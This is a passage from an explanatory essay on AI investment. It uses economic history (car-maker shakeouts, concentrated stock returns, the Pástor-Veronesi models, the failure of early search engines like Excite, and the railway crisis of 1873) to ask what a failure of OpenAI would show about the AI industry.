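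An earlier version of his study, from 2004, put innovators' share of the total savings at about 2.2% for 1948 to 2001. Innovators kept about 7% of the savings at first, and that share then shrank by about 20% a year. Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year forever. At an illustrative discount rate of 9% a year, those savings are worth about $1,111 today. The innovator's share starts at $7 a year and shrinks by 20% a year, so it is worth only about $24 today, or 2.2% of the total.

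The estimate is an average that includes a great deal of progress nobody tried to sell, such as the results of public research. A company with a patented drug or a dominant search engine keeps far more of the value it creates. The estimate also depends on what counts as a normal return on capital, because it includes only profits above that return.

Investors can still make money when innovators keep only a small share of the gains. The 2.2% comes on top of a normal return, so an industry could pass on nearly all the benefits of its technology and still repay its capital. Nordhaus's estimate therefore does little to weaken the revenue claim, but it does weaken the price claim if investors have paid for a much bigger share. Suppose AI permanently raises the world's output by 4%. At the same discount rate, that would be worth roughly $50 trillion today. If AI companies kept 2.2% of it, they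 would together be worth $1.1 trillion more than the capital invested in them, while OpenAI alone was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors at these prices are relying on AI companies to keep more than the average innovator, which might happen if, for instance, new models become so expensive that only two or three companies can afford to build them.

### Why most car makers disappeared

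Competition also drives companies out, even when their market is growing quickly. In *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (2001), the economist Steven Klepper studied every company that made cars for sale in the United States between 1895 and 1966. The number of new entrants rose each year until 1907, when 82 companies entered. The number of car makers peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to nine by 1941. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made more than 80% of the cars after 1930.

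Car making had become the largest industry in the country by 1929. About 700 car companies had come and gone by 1941. Each exit, like the failure of a small start-up, was only weak evidence about the industry, and an investor who treated each one as evidence against the car would have been badly misled.

Klepper explains such a *shakeout*, a sharp fall in the number of companies in an industry, by arguing that research is worth more to larger companies. Suppose an improvement costs $1 million to develop and saves $10 a car. It pays off for a company that makes 200,000 cars and saves $2 million, but not for one that makes 20,000 and saves $200,000. Large companies therefore improve faster, earn more on each car and grow further. As the industry's output rises, the price falls, until new companies can no longer enter at a profit and the weakest existing ones have to leave. The leading companies'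 returns were extremely high at first, but they fell too.

If this is right, early entrants should have an advantage, because they have had longer to grow. Klepper compared 219 companies that entered by 1904, 271 that entered from 1905 to 1909 and 235 that entered later. The three groups had similar survival rates for about seven years, after which the earliest group did best and the latest did worst. Companies whose founders had no relevant experience also tended to do worse.

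Economists disagree about the cause of shakeouts. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* attributes the one among American tyre makers in the 1920s mainly to a single invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916. Companies that failed to adopt new technology had to leave. Klepper replies that if a single invention caused a shakeout, early entrants should have an advantage only while they are young, but among car makers the advantage appeared later. In both explanations, companies disappear because the technology is improving. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) describes shakeouts as common in new industries and examines televisions and penicillin as well as cars and tyres.

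Klepper counted a company as an exit when it stopped making cars, so not every exit was an insolvency or a forced sale. Of the entrants, 120 were existing businesses from other industries, which may have gone back to their old products. Only about 6% left through a merger or a sale to another car maker. Walter Chrysler, a former president of Buick, formed Chrysler by reorganising Maxwell and Chalmers, two leading companies that had merged after falling on hard times.

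In Klepper's model, a few giants take over even though rivals copy every innovation for free after one period, because only the giants can spread the cost of the next improvement over enough sales. This is a possible answer to Gruber's argument that generative AI has "no technical moat" and so cannot support a lasting giant. But the model also assumes that companies keep their existing customers, which may not be true of ChatGPT's free users, who can switch in a minute.

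The car industry is also an imperfect precedent for OpenAI's failure, because most of the car companies that vanished were small, and late entrants were the most vulnerable. OpenAI is an early entrant with very large sales, the kind of company Klepper would expect to survive, so its failure would be more surprising than that of a typical car maker. Still, an early lead did not guarantee independence. Olds Motor Works was among the leading car makers in 1901 but was part of General Motors by 1908.

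### A few shares make most of the money

Failure is also common among companies large enough to sell shares to the public. In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026), the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder calculated the returns on all 29,754 common stocks listed in the United States between 1926 and 2025. He measured how many dollars each company's shareholders gained beyond what they would have earned on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government.

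| Companies | Share of all companies | Result compared with Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|
| 17,197 | 59.1% | Lost $10.7 trillion |
| 10,802 | 37.1% | Gained just enough to offset those losses |
| 1,082 | 3.7% | Account for the whole net gain of $91 trillion |

46 companies produced half of the $91 trillion. The average return on a share over its life was more than 30,000%, but the median was −6.9%. Other countries have a similar pattern. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, summarises Bessembinder's study of 64,000 shares around the world from 1991 to 2020, in which 2.4% of companies accounted for the entire net gain.

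This is partly because a share can lose no more than 100% but can gain without limit, and compounding exaggerates the difference. If a share has an equal chance each year of rising 60% or falling 40%, its average annual return is 10%, and $100 invested for ten years grows to an average of $259. But an investor who gets five good years and five bad ones ends up with $82, and the chance of losing money is 62%. The average is high because a few investors get eight or nine good years.

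An investor who buys one AI company at random should expect to do worse than the market, even if AI companies as a group do well. Petajisto (2023), in *Underperformance of Concentrated Stock Positions*, found that the median American share returned 7.9% less than the market over ten years. Few people pick at random, but Bessembinder, quoted by Morrow (2026) in *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*, advises investors to ask whether they have the skill to identify the winners in advance.

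An investor in a broad fund does not need to pick the successful companies. The American stock market as a whole returned 10.1% a year over a century, against 3.3% for Treasury bills, although most companies did worse than the bills. A fund that holds only AI companies protects its owner against choosing the wrong developer, but not against a fall in the whole sector.

By the end of 2026, even a broad American fund had a large part of its money in AI. Gains had become more concentrated, with 13 companies producing half of all the net wealth created since 2017 and Nvidia alone producing 9.3%. Nvidia's earlier shareholders have already made those gains, and someone who buys now needs the company to do better than investors already expect. Bessembinder's figures leave out companies that never listed, which include most start-ups, so they probably understate how often young companies fail.

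### Why doubt makes a growth share more expensive

Investors know that a few companies will do extremely well, and they pay for the chance of owning one of them. As a result, a share can be worth more when the company's future is more uncertain.

Suppose a company will grow at a steady rate for *T* years, but nobody knows the rate. Investors' beliefs about it follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of *g* and a standard deviation of *s*. At a growth rate of *G*, the company ends up exp(*GT*) times its present size, where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The exponent *GT* is also normally distributed, with an average of *gT* and a variance of *s*²*T*². The expected value of exp of a normally distributed number is exp of its average plus half its variance, so:

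expected growth over *T* years = exp(*gT* + *s*²*T*²/2)

The table gives the result for average growth of 8% a year over ten years.

| Uncertainty about the growth rate (*s*) | Expected size after ten years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| None | 2.23 |
| 4% | 2.41 |
| 7% | 2.84 |
| 10% | 3.67 |

Uncertainty about growth raises the company's average future size because fast growth adds more than slow growth takes away. At 18% a year the company grows to 6.05 times its present size, and at −2% it shrinks to 0.82 times. The average of the two is 3.43, compared with 2.23 if growth were certain to be 8%.

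Now suppose that OpenAI fails and investors conclude that AI will be a more ordinary business than they had thought, in which no company takes over the economy but demand doesn't collapse either. They still expect growth of 8% a year, but *s* falls from 10% to 4%. If share prices are proportional to expected size, the surviving companies' shares fall by 34%.

The price could fall this way even as the revenue claim became more likely. Suppose the industry will repay its capital if it grows to at least 1.5 times its present size in ten years. If *s* falls from 10% to 4%, the probability of that growth rises from 65% to 84%, because very bad outcomes become less likely along with very good ones. The price falls because the very good outcomes, which mattered a great deal to shareholders, are now less likely, but the industry does not need them to repay its capital.

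If investors with *s* at 10% suddenly learned the exact growth rate, the price would fall in about 69% of cases and rise in the other 31%, sometimes enormously. The gains and losses would balance on average. So a price that turns out to have been too high was not necessarily a mistake, though most of the people who paid it would lose money.

The finance professors Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi used this effect to challenge the usual view that the technology boom of the late 1990s was a bubble. The Nasdaq index closed at a record 5,049 on 10 March 2000, and by October 2002 it had fallen 78%, to 1,114. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004), they calculated how uncertain investors would have had to be about future profits to justify the prices at the peak. They found the required uncertainty high but plausible, partly because it also implied price swings about as large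 as those that occurred.

Uncertainty about a company's growth can raise its share price. In a standard formula, a share's price equals next year's dividend divided by the discount rate minus the dividend's growth rate. At a discount rate of 20%, a price of 50 times that dividend requires growth of 18% a year if that growth is certain. If the growth rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4%, an average of 13.06% is enough.

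This shows that rational investors could have paid those prices, but not that the investors of 2000 were rational. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge good examples of irrational behaviour at the time. Other economists have suggested that prices were too high because it was hard to bet against the shares. The formula can also justify almost any price if the period is long enough. Over 20 years, with the same 8% average growth, raising *s* from zero to 10% increases the expected size from about 5 to 37 times the present size. No industry can grow much faster than the economy for ever, and competition usually removes exceptional profits long before growth has to slow.

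### When a technology's risk becomes everyone's risk

Pástor and Veronesi later gave a second reason why prices might fall as a technology succeeds. It depends on the difference between *firm-specific risk*, which affects one company and shrinks as an investor holds more companies, and *systematic risk*, which affects the whole economy and remains no matter how many companies the investor holds.

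Suppose a share will pay either $150 or $50, with equal probability. If each share's outcome is unrelated to the others and to the rest of the economy, an investor who holds a hundred such shares can almost ignore the risk and will pay about $100 for each. But if the shares all pay $150 or all pay $50 together, and the low payment comes when the investor may also have lost a job, each share is worth less, perhaps $85, even though its average payment is still $100.

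In the model that Pástor and Veronesi (2009) present in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, a new technology moves from one kind of risk to the other:

1. A few small companies try out a technology, and nobody knows how productive it will be. The rest of the economy does not use it, so a diversified investor would hardly notice if it failed.
2. Investors learn from the small companies' results. Most new technologies disappoint and stay small. In the basic version of the model, only about 2% ever spread to the whole economy.
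3. If the results are good, investors expect higher profits, and the small companies' shares rise.
4. More good results make it likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Everybody's income will then depend on how well it works, so its risk becomes systematic.
5. Investors demand a higher return for bearing that risk, which means paying a lower price for the same expected profits. Eventually this outweighs the good news, and the shares fall although the technology has won.

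The investors make no mistakes and earn a fair return on average. The rise and fall in prices looks like a bubble afterwards because people study the few technologies that succeeded. Nobody could have known in advance which those would be.

Pástor and Veronesi compared the model with two episodes. They used beta, a share's sensitivity to the market, to track systematic risk.

| | Railways | Internet |
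|---|---|---|
| Shares that used the new technology | Railway shares in New York | Nasdaq index |
| Fall in their price | 58% from June 1853 to October 1857 | 78% from March 2000 to October 2002 |
| Other American shares | Fell 34% over the same months | Rose and fell much less |
| Beta | From about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856 | From 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002 |
| Spread of the technology | 9,021 miles of railway in 1850, 30,626 in 1860 | About 30 million web servers in mid-2001, 65 million in mid-2005 |

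Railway shares cost 24.9 times their annual dividends in 1846 and only 6.5 times in 1857, when the railway was becoming the country's preferred form of transport. American productivity growth rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005, after the Nasdaq collapsed.

*This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out*, a column republished by Advisor Perspectives, applies these ideas to AI. Its simplest conclusion is that AI companies' shares will become cheaper relative to their profits and assets as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer. Share prices could still rise if profits grow quickly enough. If prices fall, that would not necessarily mean AI had fallen short of expectations, and a company that fails at the same time may do so because lower share prices have made it more expensive to raise money.

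### Objections to the model

The railway evidence is thin. Before 1848, at most five railway shares have usable returns in any month, and each estimate of beta uses only 36 monthly observations. Prices also hit bottom in October 1857 during a banking panic, which would have hurt shares anyway. Pástor and Veronesi reply that interest rates rose and shares fell several months before the panic. They also date each technology's adoption partly from the share price movements their model is meant to explain, which weakens the match as evidence. The productivity figures are a more independent check.

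In March 2026, Gutierrez and Ready made a more serious criticism in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They reran the model with the original code and found that the bubble depends on an artificial assumption. In the simple version of the model, the economy either adopts the technology on one fixed date or never does. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outcome. With the original numbers, the formulas imply that the small companies would be worth about 80% less if the technology only just qualified for adoption than if it only just missed.

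In real life, businesses can adopt a technology whenever they like. When Gutierrez and Ready let the model's economy choose the best time to adopt, risk rose gradually and share prices climbed throughout the revolution. Pástor and Veronesi had also tried this version and reported that the bubble survived, but they measured the ratio of share prices to the accounting value of the companies' assets. That ratio falls late in the revolution because assets grow faster than share prices, even though prices keep rising. Gutierrez and Ready could produce a bubble in prices only with extreme assumptions that they consider implausible.

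They also looked for the mechanism in the data. If greater systematic risk had caused the crash of 2000, prices should have fallen while expected profits were still rising. Instead, the profitability of Nasdaq companies fell sharply along with their share prices. This fits the simpler explanation that investors lost money because profits were lower than they expected. It also fits Pástor and Veronesi's earlier argument about uncertainty, which the criticism does not undermine.

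Gutierrez and Ready found that profits and share prices in AI were still rising together at a stage when the bubble mechanism should already have been pushing prices down. Prices have fallen since, but the fall of 4 December 2026 followed news that OpenAI's sales were behind target. Such a fall is easier to explain by lower expected profits than by the growing importance of AI.

Pástor and Veronesi cite a study by Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips that found strong support in competitive industries, but not in concentrated ones, for the model's predictions about risk after booms. The market for leading AI models has about half a dozen developers, so it may be closer to a concentrated industry.

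Finally, the model can't account for overinvestment, because it assumes that companies spend a negligible amount trying out the technology. The big cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Pástor and Veronesi themselves note that billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused when they wrote. Investors who paid for such cables could lose their money simply because companies had laid too many, even though the internet had succeeded.

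## Search engines: early leaders failed and the business thrived

Unlike the owners of unused optical fibre, many people who invested in search engines lost money because they picked the wrong companies. In 1999, the best-known search engines were worth billions of dollars. By early 2003, the owner of one had gone bankrupt, Disney had closed another, and a third had sold for a twentieth of its earlier price. Search still became one of the most profitable businesses on the internet, mostly for Google, which had incorporated only in September 1998.

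### Four leaders and their prices

Excite, which six university friends had founded in 1993, launched its search engine in October 1995. AltaVista, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation had built to show off its hardware, followed that December and was receiving more than 80 million hits a day by 1997. Infoseek and Lycos were also running by then.

All four were still popular in August 1999, according to estimates the technology writer Richard MacManus cites in *Google in 1999*. AltaVista, Excite, Lycos and Go (Infoseek's new name) each reached between 10% and 25% of internet users. Yahoo, then mainly a directory of websites, reached about 46%, and Microsoft's MSN about 40%. These percentages overlap because many people used several sites. Google was too small to appear in the data.

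In January 1999, At Home, a company that provided fast internet access over television cables, agreed to buy Excite for about $6.7 billion. The offer was 57% above Excite's last closing share price (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 1999). The merged company, Excite@Home, filed for bankruptcy on 1 October 2001, and two other internet companies bought the Excite site that December for $10 million.

Compaq acquired AltaVista when it bought Digital. In June 1999, Compaq sold 83% of AltaVista to CMGI, an internet investment company, for $2.3 billion, valuing the whole business at about $2.8 billion. AltaVista planned to list on the stock market but dropped the plan when the boom ended. Overture, a search advertising company, bought it in February 2003 for $140 million.

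Lycos got the highest price. Kleinbard (2000) reports in *Lycos in $12.5B deal* that the Spanish internet provider Terra agreed in May 2000 to pay $12.5 billion, or $97.55 a share. Terra was paying in stock, with 2.15 of its own shares for each Lycos share. According to E-Commerce Times' *Terra Lycos Deal Nears Completion*, Terra's shares had fallen to $21.38 shortly before the deal closed in October, so Lycos shareholders received stock worth only about $46 for each share.

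| Company | Price in the boom | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Excite | $6.7bn (January 1999) | $10m (December 2001) |
| AltaVista | $2.8bn (June 1999) | $140m (February 2003) |
| Lycos | $12.5bn (May 2000) | $5.9bn (October 2000) |

At Home and CMGI also paid mostly or entirely in their own shares, which were expensive for the same reasons as the companies they bought. The boom prices are therefore a poor measure of how much money anyone had spent on search.

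Disney bought 43% of Infoseek in 1998 and the rest in 1999, made it part of its Go.com site, and decided in February 2001 to close it. By then, one of Infoseek's engineers, Li Yanhong, had moved to Beijing and co-founded Baidu, which became China's leading search engine.

### Why the portals neglected search

By 1999 all four companies ran *portals* or were trying to build them. A portal was a website that offered news, email, weather and horoscopes alongside a search box, in the hope that people would start browsing there and stay. It earned its money from advertisements on its own pages, so its owner had little reason to send users elsewhere.

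Suppose a portal earned half a cent for each page a visitor viewed. A visitor who needed six pages to find something would bring in three cents, and one who needed two would bring in one cent. Improving the search engine that much would cost the portal two-thirds of its revenue from each search.

Portals therefore often bought search from other companies. In *Search Engines in 1998, Before Google Takes the Spotlight*, MacManus describes how Yahoo sent AltaVista the queries its own directory could not answer, while Netscape gave the best places on its search page to the companies that paid most. Excite had one of those places under a two-year, $70 million deal. AltaVista had better search technology than most, but it spent its money on becoming a portal. It grew from 80 employees to more than 600 and launched a $120 million marketing campaign.

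Google ranked pages by how many other pages linked to them and how influential the linking pages were. Its rivals relied mainly on how often the user's search words appeared on a page. But many people judged search engines by how much of the web they covered, and in February 1999 Google covered 7.8% while AltaVista covered 15.5%.

Excite turned down a chance to buy Google. In the usual version of the story, told in *Excite passed up buying Google for $750,000 in 1999* (Weintraub, 2010), Page and Brin asked for $1 million. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla talked them down to $750,000, and Excite's chief executive, George Bell, rejected both prices.

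Bell told the Internet History Podcast that Excite ran hundreds of common searches on its own engine and Google's over several weeks and saw little difference. He was willing to pay the price, which he remembers as $750,000 in cash plus about 1% of Excite, but he said Page insisted that Excite replace all its search technology with Google's. Bell thought a company with hundreds of engineers might not survive the change.

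Steven Levy tells a different story in his book *In The Plex*. In his version, Page had calculated that his software would add $130,000 a day to Excite's revenue, and he wanted about $1.6 million for a few months' work before he returned to his doctorate. When the two sides searched for "Internet", Excite returned Chinese pages that happened to contain the English word, and Google returned advice on using a browser. Levy writes that Bell was upset because Google's results were so good that users would leave the site immediately, and Excite would lose the advertising revenue. Bell calls this "baloney" and says the idea never occurred to him.

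Both versions were recalled years later, and Bell was unsure even of the year. If Bell is right, Excite misjudged the product, but if Levy is right, Excite recognised that the product was better and would have hurt its business. The economics of portals make Levy's version plausible, but they don't show what Bell was thinking.

The famous price may also be far too low. Just before At Home's offer, 1% of Excite was worth more than $40 million, though it would have been worth less if the talks took place earlier, in 1998. Weintraub also acknowledges that Excite might not have turned Google into what it later became.

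### The missing revenue

At first, Google did not know how to make much money from search either. Its site carried no advertising, and it licensed its technology to companies such as Netscape. Licensing never became a large business, and together with other small sources it brought in only $19.5 million in 2001.

GoTo.com, founded by Bill Gross, had already found a better way to charge. From February 1998, advertisers bid for a high place in the results of a particular search and paid GoTo for each click on their link. By July, some were paying as much as a dollar a click. Open Text had tried selling places in its search results in 1996, which caused an outcry.

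Search suits advertising because users type in what they want. Someone who searches for "contact lenses" may be about to buy some, while someone reading a portal's horoscope could be interested in anything. Paid search also removed the portals' reason to neglect search, because a company that charges by the click earns money when the user leaves.

GoTo's weakness was that it mixed advertisements with search results. Levy complained in Newsweek in 1999 that a search for the New York Yankees produced ten advertisers before the baseball team's site, which Google listed first. Google began selling text advertisements in 2000 and displayed them beside the ordinary results. In 2002 it switched its main advertising programme, AdWords, to charging by the click, as GoTo did.

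Google also considered how often people clicked on each advertisement. Suppose a lawyer bids $1.00 per click for the search "back pain" and one searcher in a hundred clicks, while a physiotherapist bids $0.50 and four in a hundred click. Per hundred searches, the lawyer's advertisement earns $1 and the physiotherapist's earns $2. GoTo would have put the lawyer first for bidding more, while Google would have put the physiotherapist first, which earned more money and was probably more useful to someone with back pain.

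GoTo, which had renamed itself Overture, sued Google in 2002 for infringing its patent. Yahoo then bought Overture, and in 2004 Google settled the case by giving Yahoo some of its own shares. The company that invented the business model received something for it, but far less than Google earned.

Google kept its finances private until April 2004, when it applied to list its shares. Google's *Form S-1* (2004) contained these figures:

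| Year | Revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $0.2m | −$6.1m |
| 2000 | $19.1m | −$14.7m |
| 2001 | $86.4m | $7.0m |
| 2002 | $347.8m | $99.7m |
| 2003 | $961.9m | $105.6m |

The company attributed its first profit to AdWords. Advertising provided 77% of its revenue in 2001 and 95% in 2003.

### What Excite's bankruptcy showed in 2001

Excite@Home's bankruptcy in October 2001 was poor evidence that search had no future, because the company's main troubles had little to do with search. Its biggest business was supplying internet access through cable companies, and two of them, Cox and Comcast, had announced that they would leave. It had paid $350 million in cash, plus shares, for an online greeting-card company that it sold less than two years later for $35 million. In the summer of 2001, its auditors doubted that it could survive, and its lenders demanded $50 million back.

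The sceptic had some reason to worry. Internet advertising had collapsed, which would have been serious if search engines could earn money only the way portals did. AltaVista had abandoned its plan to go public, and Disney had given up on Go.com. But these failures were not independent evidence, because the companies sold the same kind of advertising in the same slump.

Other evidence available that month suggested the opposite. People were still using Excite, whose site had received 28.7 million visitors in August. Advertisers had been paying GoTo for clicks for more than three years, and anyone could see that Google was now selling advertisements too. The strongest evidence, Google's profit for 2001, was not public.

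Suppose, for illustration, that someone gave the revenue claim for search a probability of 0.6 before Excite@Home's bankruptcy. Given the company's other troubles, its probability of failing might have been 0.50 if the claim was true and 0.60 if it was false, so the bankruptcy lowers the probability of the claim to 0.56. Suppose also that the probability of advertisers paying GoTo's prices for three years was 0.60 if the claim was true and 0.20 if it was false. The fact that they did pay raises the probability of the claim to 0.79. The sceptic considered the bankruptcy but ignored GoTo, which was much more informative.

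Anyone who concluded from the same bankruptcy that portals had a poor future would have been closer to the truth. Excite had more in common with the other portals than with Google, so its failure was stronger evidence about portals than about search engines. But in 2001 most people thought of Excite as a search engine, and it was hard to know which description would matter.

### Right about search, wrong about the shares

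In January 1999, an investor who expected search to become a huge business could not buy Google's shares on the stock market, because Google did not go public until August 2004. The obvious alternative was to buy shares in the leading search companies that were already listed.

Excite's shares cost $67.50 just before At Home's offer. Excite@Home's *@Home Network and Excite Complete Merger* (1999) reports that each became 1.04 At Home shares. At Home Corporation's *Prospectus* (1999) records that At Home's shares reached $149.31 in May 1999, when $100 invested in Excite before the offer was worth $230. A share split later turned the 1.04 shares into 2.08. Excite@Home's *Prospectus* (2001) gives a price of $2.28 on 20 July 2001, so the $100 had become about $7 ten weeks before the bankruptcy.

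Similar estimates are possible for Lycos and AltaVista.

| $100 invested in | Starting point | End point | Amount left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excite | Share price, January 1999 | Share price, July 2001 | $7 |
| Lycos | Highest share price in the year before the merger | Value in Terra shares, October 2000 | $49 |
| AltaVista | Price CMGI paid, June 1999 | Price Overture paid, February 2003 | $5 |

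Together, the three investments would have turned $300 into about $61, a loss of about 80%. This figure is rough because the dates differ, the calculation leaves out Infoseek, and AltaVista never went public, so most people could not have bought it at CMGI's price. Starting from Lycos's highest price exaggerates the loss, but stopping in October 2000 understates it, because technology shares kept falling for another two years.

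Some venture capitalists did much better. Kleiner Perkins had backed Excite, and Sequoia Capital had backed Yahoo. After Bell turned Google down, he told Kleiner Perkins he did not object to its investing, and in June 1999 the two firms led a $25 million investment in Google. Google's profit in 2003 alone was more than four times that amount. These investors did not have to know in 1999 whether Excite or Google would win, because they could own both.

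In *Is It a Bubble?*, a memo to clients of the investment firm Oaktree, Howard Marks (2025) quotes his colleague Bob O'Leary on when this strategy works. If an investor puts $100 into the shares of each of ten companies, and one grows twentyfold while the others become worthless, the $1,000 becomes $2,000. If the investor instead lends each company $100 for a year at 8% interest, the winner repays only $108. If the nine failures repay 30 cents on the dollar, the investor gets back $378 in total. Shareholders can therefore profit even when most companies in an industry fail and its lenders lose money.

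But shareholders do well only if the winner is among the ten. O'Leary points out that in search and social media the early leaders, Lycos and MySpace, lost to companies that came later, and in that case it makes no difference whether someone bought shares or debt. An investor in AI has more choice than an investor in search had in 1999, since Anthropic and Alphabet are already listed, but that helps only if one of today's companies eventually wins.

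### The comparison with OpenAI

Many writers cite the history of search engines to argue that OpenAI's lead may not last. Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) notes that Google did not exist when Netscape and Microsoft were fighting over browsers, and that the company with the best chatbot may not exist yet either. In *Is OpenAI Today's Netscape?* (2025), John Battelle discusses the venture capitalist Fred Wilson's question of whether the contest over chatbots is distracting people from a more important product, as the browser war distracted them from search.

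Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise, reasoned that search won because it solved a problem everyone had, finding things on the web. He thought the equivalent problem in AI was that chatbots could not act for their users, partly because sites such as Amazon blocked AI agents. He suggested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini might be more like AOL and CompuServe, the closed online services people used before the web. If so, OpenAI's failure would be evidence against one way of selling AI, much as Excite's was evidence against portals.

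Two less detailed articles compare OpenAI with AltaVista. BlueSky Thinking's *5 Reasons Why OpenAI Could Be Tomorrow’s Forgotten Pioneer* argues that AltaVista's technical lead was real but temporary, and that it had nothing else to keep its users when Google overtook it. Venture Square draws the same lesson about technical leads and adds that AltaVista's successive owners shifted its focus away from search. OpenAI, however, has no other business to distract it from AI as portals distracted AltaVista from search.

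The search example also weakens the argument that OpenAI cannot become a lasting giant if its free users can switch in a minute. Gruber's argument about commodities might suggest this, but people could leave Google as easily as they had left AltaVista, and most never paid it anything. Google still kept them for more than two decades and became very profitable, because its results stayed good and advertisers paid. However, Google had a clear lead in quality for years, while the leading AI developers overtake one another every few weeks. Ben-Zur notes that Yahoo's traffic and AOL's subscribers did not save them, and argues that the lasting winners controlled something others had to pay to use. She thinks Nvidia may be in that position now.

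The biggest difference between search and AI is the cost. Google lost $20.8 million in total before it became profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's operating loss was about that much every four hours, before adjusting for inflation. Google spent $227 million on equipment from 2001 to 2003, while the four biggest cloud companies planned to spend more than 2,800 times as much in 2026. An unknown AI start-up would find it much harder to repeat Google's rise, and an AI leader's failure would leave far larger unpaid bills.

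High costs also make it harder for the revenue claim to hold. In 1999, search engines had plenty of users but needed a way to make money from them. Once they found one, the business soon became profitable because each search cost so little. OpenAI already has a large revenue, but its costs are more than twice that, so a new source of revenue would help only if it were enormous.

Advertising is an obvious candidate. Battelle (2026) compares OpenAI's start with Google's in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*. OpenAI's advertising business reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion within six months. Battelle estimates that it will bring in about $500 million in its first full year, compared with $169 million for Google, adjusted for inflation. The Google figure seems to include licensing revenue, so OpenAI's lead may be even larger.

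OpenAI, however, had promised $2.5 billion in the first year and $100 billion in the fifth. Battelle calculates that if OpenAI matched Google's growth over five years, it would fall $67 billion short of the fifth-year target. The remaining $33 billion would cover only about nine months of operating losses at the late-2026 rate.

Battelle doubts that OpenAI can grow even that fast. When Google launched AdWords, less than 5% of companies' marketing budgets went to digital advertising, so Google could grow as advertisers moved online. The share is now above 70%, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple receive 63% of the digital spending. OpenAI would have to take much of its revenue from them.

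People also chose search as an example because they know how it ended. Suppose that 100 new technologies each have an early leader, that 10 become profitable industries, and that the leader fails in half of those 10 and in all of the other 90. Then 95 leaders fail, only five of them in industries that thrive. Nobody writes about most of the other 90. Excite, like Smith's examples, therefore shows only that a leader can fail in a thriving industry. AI is already much further along than most new technologies ever get, so its chances are better than five in 95, but the evidence for that is what customers are paying for AI now, not the history of search.

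## Railways, telecoms and solar power: what single failures showed

Excite's bankruptcy hurt hardly anyone except its owners, lenders and staff, but a wider crisis followed the failure of Jay Cooke and Company, the firm of the most prominent banker in the United States. After it closed on 18 September 1873, the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days, and within two years a third of the country's railway bonds had stopped paying interest. Yet railways worked, and Americans went on to build far more of them. The telecoms company WorldCom (2002) and the solar panel maker Solyndra (2011) also failed in sectors whose technology succeeded, but for different reasons, and investors should have learned different things from them.

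### Jay Cooke and the crisis of 1873

Cooke had made his fortune selling government bonds to the public to pay for the Union side of the Civil War. He then promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a planned railway from Lake Superior to Puget Sound (Ahamed 2026, *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*). As a share of the world economy, that would be more than $1 trillion today.

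The stock market was small, so railway companies raised more than three-quarters of their construction money by selling bonds. A company can skip a dividend in a bad year, but it defaults if it misses an interest payment.

By the beginning of 1873, Cooke had raised only $14 million, and workers had laid less than a third of the track. Europeans had bought fewer American securities since France and Prussia went to war in 1870, and the Rothschilds would handle American railway bonds only with a government guarantee. Cooke kept the project going by lending it his depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time. In September, New York's largest banks refused to lend him any more.

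The trouble spread within hours. The next day's New-York Tribune, reproduced in *Jay Cooke & Company (Philadelphia, PA)*, reported that two other railways were in difficulty, that the firm of Richard Schell had also failed, and that there was a run on the Union Trust Company. Investors then sold railway bonds of all kinds, and construction of new lines stopped. A half-built railway earns almost nothing, so a company that could not sell new bonds to finish its line would soon be unable to pay interest on its old ones.

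Some of the defaults that followed Cooke's failure would have happened anyway. A year earlier, barely 100 of the country's 350 railway companies were paying dividends. Companies had built competing lines over the same routes, and many lines ran through states too thinly populated to supply enough passengers and freight. The crisis brought the unavoidable defaults forward and probably caused others by cutting off credit to companies that could have paid their debts with a few more years of borrowing.

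Many investors came to doubt railways in general, but the Northern Pacific was not typical of them. The historian Richard White told Smithsonian Magazine that it was, in hindsight, probably the riskiest of Cooke's investments. Its failure to find buyers for its bonds was good evidence against other lines through empty country, but much weaker evidence against a railway between two large cities with plenty of existing traffic.

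The network had grown about 10% a year, from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872. It then grew by less than 4% a year, to about 93,000 miles in 1880, and passed 160,000 by 1890. Ahamed estimates that the crisis set the network back by half a decade. Two smaller booms followed, and both ended in busts.

The Northern Pacific's history shows how little completing a railway could do for its investors. Its bondholders had to exchange their bonds for shares when the company was reorganised in 1875. The line reached the Pacific coast in 1883, but the company went bankrupt again ten years later.

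Holding many bonds would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because interest on sound bonds makes up for defaults only slowly, as in O'Leary's example of lending to ten companies. An earlier generation of investors had already learned from railway shares, which Pástor and Veronesi studied, that a growing network did not guarantee good returns.

Ahamed thinks the AI boom is vulnerable in a similar way. Railway construction averaged about 2.5% of the American economy in the 1870s and 1880s, and he expects AI infrastructure to take up 2% to 3%. He worries about the industry's growing reliance on borrowing and thinks one of the original AI start-ups could conceivably run out of money before it meets its investment goals.

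The comparison is limited because Cooke ran a bank and OpenAI has no depositors. OpenAI's failure would spread more slowly, unless frightened lenders stopped financing the whole sector, as bond buyers did with railways in 1873.

### WorldCom, Global Crossing and the traffic claim

In 1873, investors could at least see which railways were short of traffic, but in the late 1990s telecoms companies kept their traffic figures secret, and much of the industry relied on an incorrect number.

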